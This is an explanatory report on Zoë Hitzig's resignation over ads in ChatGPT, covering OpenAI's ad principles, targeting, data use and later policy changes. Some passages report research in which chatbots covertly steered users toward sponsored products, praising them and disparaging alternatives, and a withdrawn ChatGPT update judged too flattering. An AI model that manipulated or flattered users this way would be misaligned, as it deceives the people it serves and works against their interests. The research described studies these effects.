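# Zoë Hitzig on user trust and intimate conversations in ad-supported ChatGPT

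## Zoë Hitzig and the start of advertising in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig is an economist and poet who studies privacy. She worked for two years at OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users in the United States, and Hitzig resigned the same day. Two days later she explained why in a guest essay in The New York Times. She argued that people had confided in ChatGPT because they believed it had no hidden agenda, and that advertising built on those confidences could manipulate them. OpenAI maintains that it can use ads to pay for wide access to ChatGPT without losing users' trust, as long as it follows rules it published in advance.

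The quarrel is over conversational data, meaning what users type to a chatbot together with the past chats and memories that the company stores. (Memories are details about a user that ChatGPT saves and draws on in later conversations.)

### Hitzig's work before and at OpenAI

Hitzig studied mathematics at Harvard, then history and philosophy of science at Cambridge, and finished a doctorate in economics at Harvard in 2023. Her research centers on privacy and transparency in markets, contracts and other forms of communication, according to Stanford Law School's short biography, *Zoë Hitzig*. A profile also titled *Zoë Hitzig*, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet, includes algorithms among her research subjects and lists two poetry collections, *Mezzanine* and *Not Us Now*. She was also a Junior Fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows from 2023 to 2026, including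 during her time in industry.

Hitzig wrote in the essay that she helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models and helped guide its safety policies, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She also wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) with the economist Cunningham and five other co-authors. The decision to sell advertising was therefore close to her own work, because ads are a way of pricing a product and she had worked on both pricing and how people used ChatGPT.

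### From the announcement to the resignation

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would start testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States within weeks. The tests would cover the free plan and ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription that OpenAI had offered in 171 countries since the previous August and was now bringing to the United States at $8 a month. In the announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI executive Fidji Simo presented the ads as a way to give more people a capable assistant with fewer limits on use.

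OpenAI was under commercial pressure when it began testing ads. According to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company had declared a "code red" in December over competition, chiefly from Google. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, said at Davos that the move to ads felt early and that OpenAI perhaps needed the revenue.

Anthropic used the plan to promote its rival chatbot, Claude. During the Super Bowl, on the weekend before the test, it ran commercials in which irritating ads interrupted people's private conversations with an AI. The tagline was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company would never run ads that way, and that advertising brings AI to people who cannot afford a subscription.

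The test began on Monday, 9 February, and Hitzig left that day. Her essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit," came out that Wednesday. CNN (2026) reported her resignation as one of several departures from AI companies that week. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, had just left with a letter that warned the world was in peril but referred only vaguely to the company. Hitzig's complaint was much more specific. She accepted that models are expensive to run and that ads bring in money, but she had "deep reservations" about OpenAI's advertising strategy.

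### The five ads principles

The January post set out five commitments, which OpenAI calls its ads principles.

1. **Mission alignment.** OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities) benefits everyone. It pursues advertising only in support of that mission and of wider access.
2. **Answer independence.** Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. They stand apart from the answers and carry a clear label.
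3. **Conversation privacy.** OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
4. **Choice and control.** Users can turn personalization off and clear the data used for ads at any time. There will always be some way to avoid ads, including a paid plan without them.
5. **Long-term value.** OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

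Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. A user can see whether an ad has a label and whether the ad-free plan still exists. It is much harder for outsiders to establish whether the company put trust before revenue in an internal decision, and the post named no outside body to check.

### How OpenAI chose an ad at launch

OpenAI showed ads to logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans, but not on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans or the business and education plans. It also excluded users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18.

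Users on the Free plan could turn off ads if they accepted fewer daily messages and lost some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers, who paid $8, also saw ads. To avoid them, they had to move to a more expensive plan or switch to the Free plan and turn off ads there.

OpenAI ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated" topics, such as health, mental health and politics. It also excluded ads from Temporary Chats (a mode that does not use or update memory), the moments after ChatGPT had generated an image, and its Atlas browser. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* collected these exceptions from the company's help pages and reported that OpenAI turned away advertisers in dating, health, financial services and politics. Other advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 to join the pilot, according to Adweek, which TechInformed cited.

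If a conversation passed those tests, OpenAI's system looked for an ad that matched its topic among those advertisers had submitted. Someone researching recipes might get an ad for meal kits or grocery delivery. Choosing an ad based only on the topic of the current conversation is called contextual targeting.

OpenAI's launch post, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), also listed the user's past chats and past interactions with ads, such as hiding or clicking on one, as signals the system could use to choose an ad. An illustration in the post included memory as well. Using this further information about the user to choose an ad is called ad personalization. When several advertisers qualified, the one OpenAI judged most relevant to the chat came first. The ad appeared below the answer and was labeled as sponsored.

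In its January announcement, OpenAI had described a narrower plan to test ads when a relevant product existed "based on your current conversation," which describes contextual targeting. It also promised a way to turn personalization off, so readers could have guessed that personalization was coming. But OpenAI did not say plainly until its February post that past chats would help to select ads.

Users had two switches, one for ad personalization and one for the use of past chats and memory. Search Engine Land explained that with personalization off, ads still appeared and were based on the current conversation. To keep that conversation from being used to select ads, users had to pay for a plan without ads, accept a free plan without ads but with tighter limits, or use a Temporary Chat.

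The default setting matters because many people never open a settings page. Personalization was on from the start, according to Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026), a post on a small website that cited OpenAI's help pages. That post would be weak evidence on its own, and OpenAI did not state the default in either of its two posts, but two other sources support the claim. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads debut as agencies test influence over clicks* described personalization as something users could opt out of, and a screenshot in a later version of OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, shows both switches on. An ordinary free user who changed nothing therefore probably got personalized ads.

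Advertisers received the total number of people who had viewed an ad and the total number who had clicked on it. OpenAI said that advertisers had no access to chats, chat history, memories or personal details.

### Private from advertisers, open to OpenAI

OpenAI's own mock-up of an ad illustrates the central point of the dispute. A user asks for help with a potluck dinner, and a sponsored enchilada kit from a fictional grocer appears below ChatGPT's tips. The grocer submitted the ad beforehand and later receives a count of views and clicks, but never learns who was planning a dinner or what else that person wrote. This fully satisfies the third principle. However, OpenAI's system still used the conversation to choose the ad, and with personalization on, it may have used conversations from last month too.

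OpenAI can keep conversations from advertisers and still use them itself to select ads. The privacy principle restricts only what OpenAI passes to other companies. Limits on how OpenAI uses the conversational data it already holds come mainly from the user's settings and the ban on ads near sensitive topics. OpenAI's wording sometimes blurs this distinction. The launch post closes with a promise that "conversations stay private," omitting the words "from advertisers."

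The ban on ads near sensitive topics, as OpenAI worded it, governs where an ad may appear. Suppose a user discusses a frightening diagnosis on Monday and asks for soup recipes on Thursday. No ad may appear beside Monday's chat, and at launch no health company could advertise at all. But OpenAI did not say in its launch post whether Monday's chat could help determine which grocery ad appears on Thursday. For users with personalization off, the system did not use other conversations to choose ads.

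This distinction was missing from much of the public argument in February. Assurances that advertisers cannot read anyone's chats, even if true, do not answer an objection to what OpenAI does with those chats. Hitzig's objection is also not evidence that OpenAI broke its word, and it does not depend on OpenAI having done so. She expected the first ads to follow the principles but worried about later ones.

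### Her move to Anthropic

On 11 March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), a month after the essay, Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of powerful AI on society. In its announcement, Anthropic named Hitzig as one of three founding hires, alongside the neuroscientist Matt Botvinick and the economist Anton Korinek. Her job was to connect the company's economic research to the training and development of its models. An undated profile, Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy's *Zoë Hitzig*, lists her as currently at the Institute and as an incoming assistant professor at the school.

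Anthropic has a stake in the debate over chatbot advertising. It earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions, and it had just run a Super Bowl campaign presenting ads as the difference between Claude and its competitors. In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, but said it would explain itself if it ever had to revisit the policy. It argued, among other things, that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company introduces ads. Hitzig's case against OpenAI rests on much the same idea.

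Hitzig's employer, Anthropic, gains if the public distrusts ads in ChatGPT, which is a reason for caution about anything she has said about ads since March. The essay is harder to judge because she published it before the appointment, and Anthropic did not say when it and Hitzig began talking. The job market can also influence researchers who have no offer. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), a Washington Post article about the trend in general, Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School argued that merely knowing these companies are hiring can narrow what researchers study and recommend.

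Hitzig now works for a rival of OpenAI, but her interest in privacy predates the dispute by years, and OpenAI has at least as direct a stake in the opposite conclusion. More importantly, much of her argument does not depend on trusting her. OpenAI has confirmed in its own posts that conversations help to select ads. She also forecast that the company would come under pressure to loosen its rules, and anyone can compare that forecast with what it later did. Her affiliation matters most for claims that rest only on her word, such as her impressions of OpenAI's priorities, which she was well placed to observe from the inside.

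It may also affect what she leaves unsaid. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the industry would not let them publish. He did not name the companies. By Anthropic's own analysis, an appreciable share of chats with Claude also touch on sensitive or deeply personal matters. If Anthropic's handling of those chats ever deserved criticism, Hitzig would be less free to offer it than she was to criticize OpenAI when she left.

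## Why she thinks confided conversations make advertising dangerous

Hitzig objects specifically to building ads on what people have told ChatGPT in confidence. She does not consider advertising wrong in itself, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* and other reports on her essay noted. She wrote that the real question was "not ads or no ads."

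### The argument

Her argument has four premises, all in a passage of the essay that Gizmodo quoted in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented 'Archive of Human Candor' Is Dangerous*.

1. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, their relationships and their religious beliefs.
2. They do so partly because they believe they are talking to something with "no ulterior agenda."
3. Their conversations have produced "an archive of human candor that has no precedent."
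4. Advertising built on that archive could manipulate people "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent."

She concludes that a record like this needs stronger protection than a company's own promises.

Hitzig's warning about manipulation applies even if no one at OpenAI means harm. Suppose a woman has told ChatGPT over several months that she sleeps badly and fears she is a poor mother. An ad system that learns from clicks might detect that people with such worries buy certain products late at night, without any employee having decided to exploit them. She would see a truthful, properly labeled ad without knowing why it had reached her at that moment. An outside researcher could hardly find out either, because the conversations that explain it are private.

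On *Justice Matters*, a Harvard Kennedy School podcast, Hitzig discussed what makes ChatGPT's data different. A social media profile consists largely of what someone chose to show other people, plus their clicks and likes. People write to a chatbot without that audience in mind, and they explain themselves at length. Search engines are a closer precedent than social media, since people have typed symptoms into them for decades. But a search is usually a few words long, while a conversation can include what happened, what the person has tried and what they are afraid of.

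She has a separate argument about incentives, which GBH's broadcast interview *Do Ads Ruin AI Search Results?* gave as her reason for leaving. The argument about confided conversations depends on different evidence.

### How much people confide

The best evidence on what people tell ChatGPT comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a usage study that Hitzig co-wrote. She and her colleagues ran a representative sample of conversations through an automated pipeline. The sample contained 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

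David Deming, another co-author, described the method in the newsletter forklightning. OpenAI's GPT-5 assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers checked its classifications against human judgments of messages from WildChat, a dataset of real ChatGPT conversations.

Only 1.9% of messages fell under "relationships and personal reflection." Deming presented this as a correction to a *Harvard Business Review* article that named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. That article drew on online forums such as Reddit and Quora, where people may be more likely to write about striking uses than dull ones.

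In mid-2025, ChatGPT received 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. That is about 2.57 billion a day, so even the 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection comes to roughly 49 million messages a day.

The share of messages is also a poor guide to how many people confide. The average user sent about 26 messages a week. If every user sent one personal message every two weeks, the share would be about 1.9%. It would be about the same if one user in fifty sent only personal messages and the rest sent none.

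The category also misses several of the subjects Hitzig named:

- **Health** belongs to "practical guidance," in a topic that also covers fitness, beauty and self-care. Together with how-to advice and creative ideation, that topic made up about 18% of messages, so health alone could exceed the 1.9%.
- **Religion** does not appear among the topics Deming described. The classifier could have counted a question about the afterlife as a search for specific information.
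- **Personal documents** can disappear into "writing." Requests to edit or critique a text made up 10.6% of messages. Someone who pastes in a letter to an estranged brother has confided a good deal, even if the task is to fix the grammar.

A broader measure in the same study overestimates intimate conversation instead. The study sorted messages by what the user wanted, and about 11% were neither questions nor requests to produce something. Euronews (2025) described that group as "personal reflection, exploration and play," which includes much that is not intimate.

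The most serious conversations make up a small share of ChatGPT use but involve many people. SiliconANGLE reported that a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about mental distress, or about one in 700 of the 700 million weekly users it had in mid-2025.

Surveys suggest that confiding is more widespread. Gizmodo's report on the usage study cited surveys in which a third of teenagers used chatbots for social interaction and about half of adult users had sought psychological support from them. These figures are compatible with the 1.9%, because the surveys counted people, including those who confided only once, while the study counted messages.

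Hitzig is right that people confide in ChatGPT on a very large scale, but her phrase "archive of human candor" describes only part of what OpenAI stores. Much of the rest is schoolwork, emails and requests for facts.

### Why people confide

There is much less evidence that people confide because they see no hidden agenda. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues questioned 179 people who had just used a chatbot in an experiment at the University of Michigan. Of these, 120 tended to trust the chatbot because it was accurate and helpful, reasons that concern its competence more than its motives. One participant came closer to Hitzig's idea, comparing chatbots to a library or a school and complaining that ads made them seem less like one.

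Alice Marwick, director of research at the nonprofit institute Data & Society, contrasted the "private vibes" of chatbots with real privacy in Captivated's podcast *AI Is Not Inevitable with Alice Marwick*. Her contrast suggests that people may confide because a chat window feels private, without thinking about the company's motives.

Others confide even though they suspect a commercial motive. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health disclosed a lot of sensitive information, but they worried that AI companies would use their data to target them with ads for related products.

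If people confide in ChatGPT because they believe it is neutral, ads should make them confide less. Early evidence does not suggest this is happening, but it is indirect. In a Forrester survey cited by Gizmodo, 83% of respondents said they would keep using free ChatGPT with ads. OpenAI reported that its ad test had no impact on its measures of consumer trust. But people could keep using ChatGPT, and say in surveys that they trust it, while confiding in it less. A better test would compare the share of personal messages before and after a user first sees ads, and OpenAI has the data to do this.

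Hitzig claimed only that the belief partly explains why people confided in ChatGPT. Most of her argument holds even if it explains little, because the record of those conversations exists whatever led people to create it. In that case she would lose the complaint that OpenAI changed the terms after people had spoken, and that some of them would have said less had they known.

### Ads hidden in answers

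Whether an ad can manipulate a chatbot's users probably depends on how it reaches them. A company could hide an ad inside the chatbot's answer, show a labeled ad below the answer based on the current topic, or base that labeled ad on something the user confided weeks earlier. Hitzig's argument centers on the last of these, but nearly all the experimental evidence is about promotion inside the answer.

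The Michigan experiment tested this kind of promotion. Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT and told participants they were assessing its personality. Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. One group received ordinary answers. For everyone else, the system identified the topic, built a profile of the user, picked a matching product and mentioned it in the answer. Some of these participants also saw a "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer that contained an ad.

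Between 67% and 88% of the people who received ads, depending on the group, noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link missed it. With GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models in the experiment, people rated answers with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Once the researchers brought up advertising, many participants called the practice manipulative or intrusive.

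Each group had only about 60 people, split between two models, so small differences in the ratings mean little. The chatbot also inserted an ad wherever one was remotely relevant, which a commercial service might not do. The experiment recorded participants' impressions but not their purchases. Tang and Shin (2026) wrote in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that many participants felt the AI had affected their decisions. But the 21 people in the original paper who planned to act on the chatbot's suggestions came from all the groups, including those who saw no ads. A chatbot can influence people without selling them anything, for example by persuading them to try a meal plan.

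Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closer to measuring purchases. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,012 Americans who read ebooks. Each participant chose a book from a catalog of about 5,500 and expected to receive it. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

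| How participants looked for a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books and hide the intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

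The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Instructing the chatbot to persuade had an enormous effect, while switching from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference. The models praised sponsored books and either added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. Conversations with more of this disparagement ended more often in a sponsored choice, but the researchers did not vary the technique, so they could not show that it was the cause.

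The stakes in the experiment were low. Most participants in every group swapped their book for one dollar, although the average book in the catalog cost $7.40. Persuaded participants kept their books about as often as everyone else, and Salvi and colleagues concluded from this that the chatbot had created real conviction. But the chatbot may equally have succeeded because people who do not care much which book they get are easy to steer. The experiment does not show that a chatbot could do the same with a mortgage or a medical treatment.

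OpenAI relies on the labels, but adding them together with a warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about ten points, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. They tested the labels in a separate round on 9–11 February, just after Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials about ads in AI. If those commercials had any effect, they probably made people warier.

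Other research is more encouraging about disclosure. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 conversations on 60 issues, found that a chatbot persuaded people less when it disclosed that it was trying to persuade them. The experiment dealt with opinions rather than products, so it does not settle whether a "Sponsored" label protects shoppers.

Models also seem to promote products at their users' expense. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits Wu and colleagues' test of 23 leading models. Most recommended a sponsored flight when the company running the chatbot gently nudged them toward it, even though it cost about twice as much. The paper also found that a short request from the user for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in 12 models.

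OpenAI has promised answer independence, a principle that rules out both the product placement in the Michigan experiment and the sales talk in the book experiment. The results are a strong reason to hold OpenAI to that principle, but they do not show that the ads it introduced in February manipulate anyone.

### Labeled ads below the answer

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) summarizes OpenAI documentation saying that ChatGPT's labeled ads are selected mainly for their relevance to the conversation. The closest match in the book experiment is the chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally. Its users chose sponsored books 26.8% of the time, somewhat above the 20% expected by chance. Unlike ChatGPT's ads, those books carried no label and appeared among the chatbot's own recommendations. Even so, the result gives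 OpenAI some support, because paid placement had a fairly small effect without a sales pitch from the chatbot.

Other studies of chatbot ads have mostly examined how people experience them. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) put ads in a simulated ChatGPT to test whether more intrusive formats changed how people used it. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected 18,576 human judgments of ads inside answers, including how smoothly an ad read and how easy it was to notice, but neither quality shows whether an ad exploits someone's fears.

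OpenAI has since begun to make ads less separate from conversations. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. This is an important difference from a hidden ad, because the user has chosen to talk to a seller. But Sponsored Agents are much closer to the openly promotional chatbot in the book experiment. More than half the participants who used that chatbot chose a sponsored book despite the labels.

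### Ads chosen from past confidences

None of these experiments tested a labeled ad chosen based on what someone had confided earlier. Salvi and colleagues studied a single shopping session and assigned sponsorship at random. They conjectured that a real advertiser who combined persuasion with personalization could achieve stronger effects.

The Michigan experiment did use profiles, which its software built from no more than half an hour of mostly routine tasks. It inferred traits such as a user's age range, gender, occupation and personality. One participant, whose education it had guessed correctly, told the chatbot "you're psychic!" Another found the profile creepy even though parts of it were wrong. Such profiling helps Hitzig's case in one respect, because a company could learn a good deal about people who never confide anything. However, all the ads were personalized, so the experiment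 cannot show whether the profiles made them more persuasive.

An audit of ChatGPT by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa found that lower-income accounts were more likely to get ads, whatever race they represented. They ran 91 simulated accounts representing different income and racial groups and collected 3,602 ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The audit recorded which ads appeared but did not measure their effect on real people. Because the users were simulated, it also could not test whether ads exploit what people confide.

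It is unclear how much ChatGPT's ads now draw on users' past conversations. OpenAI could use past chats at launch, but in August *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described ads based on the current topic, not on past chats or memories. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* noted that someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for personal conversations may see no ads. Where the system uses only the current topic, Hitzig's warning applies to what OpenAI might do later.

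Researchers could test that warning without access to OpenAI's systems. Volunteers would use a chatbot for several weeks and talk about whatever they liked. The researchers would then show everyone labeled ads below the answers. They would choose the ads based on the current topic alone for half the volunteers, and on the earlier conversations as well for the other half. If the second half bought more, and especially if they regretted more of their purchases, Hitzig would have direct evidence for the part of her argument that now has the least.

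## OpenAI's case for ads, and whether its rules have held

Until researchers run an experiment like that, the dispute depends heavily on whether OpenAI keeps to the limits it set on its ads. OpenAI argues that it has every reason to, while Hitzig predicted that the limits would give way as revenue grew. The company has changed its ads many times since February and documented most of the changes, so outsiders can check whether the limits have held.

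### The case for ads

Most people who use ChatGPT do not pay for it, and every answer costs OpenAI money to compute. In January, OpenAI argued that access to capable AI will determine whether the technology expands opportunity or deepens divides. Without ads, the company would have to tighten the limits on free use or get more money from subscribers and business customers. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that unlike its big rivals, OpenAI has no other businesses to offset these costs. The analysis does not endorse the ads, but it supports OpenAI's account of why it needs them.

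Altman made the same argument in his reply to Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials. He described Anthropic as selling an expensive product to people who can afford it, and said that OpenAI's users would reject ads like the ones in the commercials.

To address the fear that ads could bias ChatGPT's advice, OpenAI runs them on separate systems from the chat model and does not let advertisers shape or rank answers, according to its help page. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the ad below its answer, so users who want to ask about an ad must first share it with the chatbot. The settings and ad-free plans introduced at launch also let users limit or avoid ads.

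Finally, OpenAI has a financial reason to keep its users' trust. It earns much of its income from subscriptions and business contracts, and users who begin to doubt ChatGPT's answers can easily switch to Claude or Gemini. Facebook could disappoint its users at less risk because leaving it meant leaving their friends behind.

On 26 March, OpenAI reported that ads had no impact on its trust measures and that users rarely dismissed the ads. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, OpenAI wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong." That is a weaker claim, because a score can fall and still be strong. OpenAI gave no figures in either post and did not explain how it measures trust.

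There is little outside evidence on how users feel about the ads. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reported a poll of 409 online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada, conducted on 6–9 February. Nearly all respondents were therefore guessing how they would react to ads they had never seen. Forrester concluded that the vast majority would accept some ads in return for a free service, depending on how easy the ads were to ignore, how much each person cared about privacy and whether they believed the answers were unbiased.

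### Hitzig's prediction

Hitzig's worry about later ads was that advertising would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules."

Once ads bring in a lot of money, employees have revenue targets to meet and advertisers ask for better results. Someone proposes a change that would raise revenue but slightly reduce privacy, and it looks reasonable compared with the previous change. After enough such changes, the company may be doing something it would have refused to do at the start.

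Altman had already changed his position once. According to Deda's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (2026), he told an audience at Harvard in May 2024 that he hated ads and called combining them with AI "uniquely unsettling." He described advertising as a "last resort." *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) linked the reversal to a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026, projected in internal documents obtained by The Information.

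Hitzig's main precedent is Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on changes to its policies. It abolished the votes in 2012. Most voters in the final ballot opposed the change, but turnout fell far short of the 30% of users Facebook required.

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, charged Facebook with deceiving its users. In 2009 Facebook had said that new privacy settings would give people more control, but according to the FTC, the change made public some information that users had marked as private, such as their friend lists. Facebook had also promised not to share personal information with advertisers, yet for a time advertisers could receive the user ID of someone who clicked on an ad. Facebook settled without admitting the charges. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over further charges, including that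 it had used phone numbers given for account security to target ads.

The phone numbers are the closest parallel to Hitzig's fear, because people gave them for one purpose and Facebook used them for another. But one company's history shows only that this can happen. The FTC was able to act because Facebook had broken promises that were still in force, and a company can often avoid that by rewriting the promise first.

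OpenAI says it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, but Hitzig also pointed to reports that it already optimized for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. In November 2025, The New York Times reported that the head of ChatGPT had set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The newspaper also described an update from that April that did well in tests of whether users came back, although staff who tried it found it too flattering. OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it within days.

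These reports suggest that OpenAI's principle is narrower than it sounds, but they do not prove that OpenAI broke it, since someone can open ChatGPT every day and spend very little time in it. The flattery came before the ads, so ads cannot have caused it, and a company funded by subscriptions also wants people to come back. Ads add another motive, because each extra conversation is another chance to show an ad.

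### What changed after February

The table compares the launch with OpenAI's later documents. A rule here means anything OpenAI promised in its January and February posts, including the five principles and the limits it set for the test.

| Subject | February 2026 | Latest position | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Ad most relevant to the chat comes first | Relevance and advertisers' bids both count (autumn) | Changed practice, same rule |
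| Placement | Below answers | Also during image generation, as a test (October) | Changed practice, same rule |
| Audience | Logged-in US adults on Free and Go | Also logged-out users (April) and other countries (from spring) | Changed practice, same rule |
| Chats about medical, legal or financial advice | No ads near "sensitive or regulated topics" | No automatic block (April); personal hardship still excluded | Broken rule, on a strict reading |
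| Health and finance advertisers | Turned away | Approved US advertisers in listed categories (July) | Changed practice, same rule |
| Purchase data | Not mentioned | OpenAI may receive it from advertisers (30 April) | No rule covered it |
| Customer lists | Not mentioned | Custom audiences (terms in June, in use by August) | Changed practice, same rule |
| Marketing cookies | Not mentioned | OpenAI shares identifiers to promote itself elsewhere (30 April) | No rule covered it |

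The change to OpenAI's rule on ads near advice comes closest to a broken promise. The company's February post said that "during our test" ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics, including health. In April, according to the changelog of its *Ad policies*, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice, though it was still calling the program a pilot in May. OpenAI can reply that the post also promised to "expand responsibly as safeguards mature," and that it announced the change in the changelog. But Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* found in August that the post still contained the old wording, despite three updates about other matters.

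The new rule depends on how personal a conversation is. A general question about allergy tablets may now qualify for an ad, but a conversation about a serious illness affecting the user, a relative or a close friend does not. The company SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare prompts it tested in July. As Search Engine Journal pointed out, those were shopping queries, so the figure does not show that ads appeared beside private health conversations.

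OpenAI has also expanded the list of permitted advertisers. Approved US companies can now promote health insurance, dietary supplements, medical tests, credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. OpenAI still refuses ads for diet pills, debt settlement and health products that exploit distress or body image. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the success stories OpenAI published in October included WeightWatchers, a weight-loss company. The rules can also change quickly. On 10 August they excluded legal services, but later that month OpenAI allowed licensed US lawyers to advertise.

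#### Auctions and outcomes

The change in ranking has received less attention but matters more to Hitzig's argument. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that an OpenAI system writes search queries based on the conversation and matches ads to them. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets what the user wants across several messages and runs an auction among the advertisers.

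OpenAI calls this a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In such auctions, the system usually multiplies each bid by a relevance score. Suppose one grocer bids $5 a click with a score of 0.4, and another bids $3 with a score of 0.8. The second wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays $2.50 a click, just enough to beat its rival. Relevance still matters a lot, but a less relevant advertiser can now win by bidding enough. OpenAI has not published its exact formula.

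The system also selects ads for their expected "outcomes." Advertisers can set it to aim for purchases or sign-ups, and by August most campaigns either paid by the click or aimed for such results. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) said that data on what people do after clicking would help the company show more relevant ads. Hitzig had warned of a system that learns what works on people from their conversations and reactions. OpenAI now has both kinds of data, at least for users who leave personalization on. That does not show that its system exploits anyone's fears, but it makes her warning less hypothetical than it was in February.

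Pogorelec describes ads based only on the current topic, but according to OpenAI's later help page, past chats and memories can also influence ads when personalization is on. The difference may be because OpenAI is not initially offering personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

#### Data from advertisers

At launch, OpenAI discussed what advertisers would learn from it, and it has since begun collecting data from them. PPC Land (2026) reported that the US privacy policy of 30 April was the first to state that OpenAI may receive information about people's purchases from advertisers. PPC Land saw this as the kind of quiet step Hitzig had warned about, making ChatGPT more like established ad platforms.

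OpenAI's *Conversion Terms* (2026), dated 12 June, go further by letting advertisers send OpenAI email addresses, phone numbers, and records of website visits and purchases, which it may use to "create custom audiences." A custom audience is a group of particular people an advertiser wants to reach, such as its past customers. Records of website visits could also allow retargeting, which means showing people ads from a company whose site they have visited. In October, OpenAI announced that LiveRamp and two other data companies could help advertisers send it this information. StackAdapt, an ad-buying platform, has been a partner since at least May, but OpenAI said its own system makes every decision about which ad to show.

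None of this violates OpenAI's promise to keep conversations private from advertisers, because the data flows from advertisers to OpenAI. But in February OpenAI also promised guardrails against narrow targeting. The *Conversion Terms* set no minimum size for a custom audience, so they do not show how narrow one can be. OpenAI also has not explained the practice clearly to users. Its help page describes ads as using information that "stays within ChatGPT," and its list of signals about the user omits customer lists and purchases.

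The marketing cookies are a separate issue, because OpenAI uses them to promote its own products on other companies' sites. OpenAI sends social networks and advertising platforms identifiers, such as an IP address or a scrambled version of an email address, that they can match to their own users. It may also tell them whether someone has signed up for free ChatGPT. According to The Keyword, this sharing is on by default for free users.

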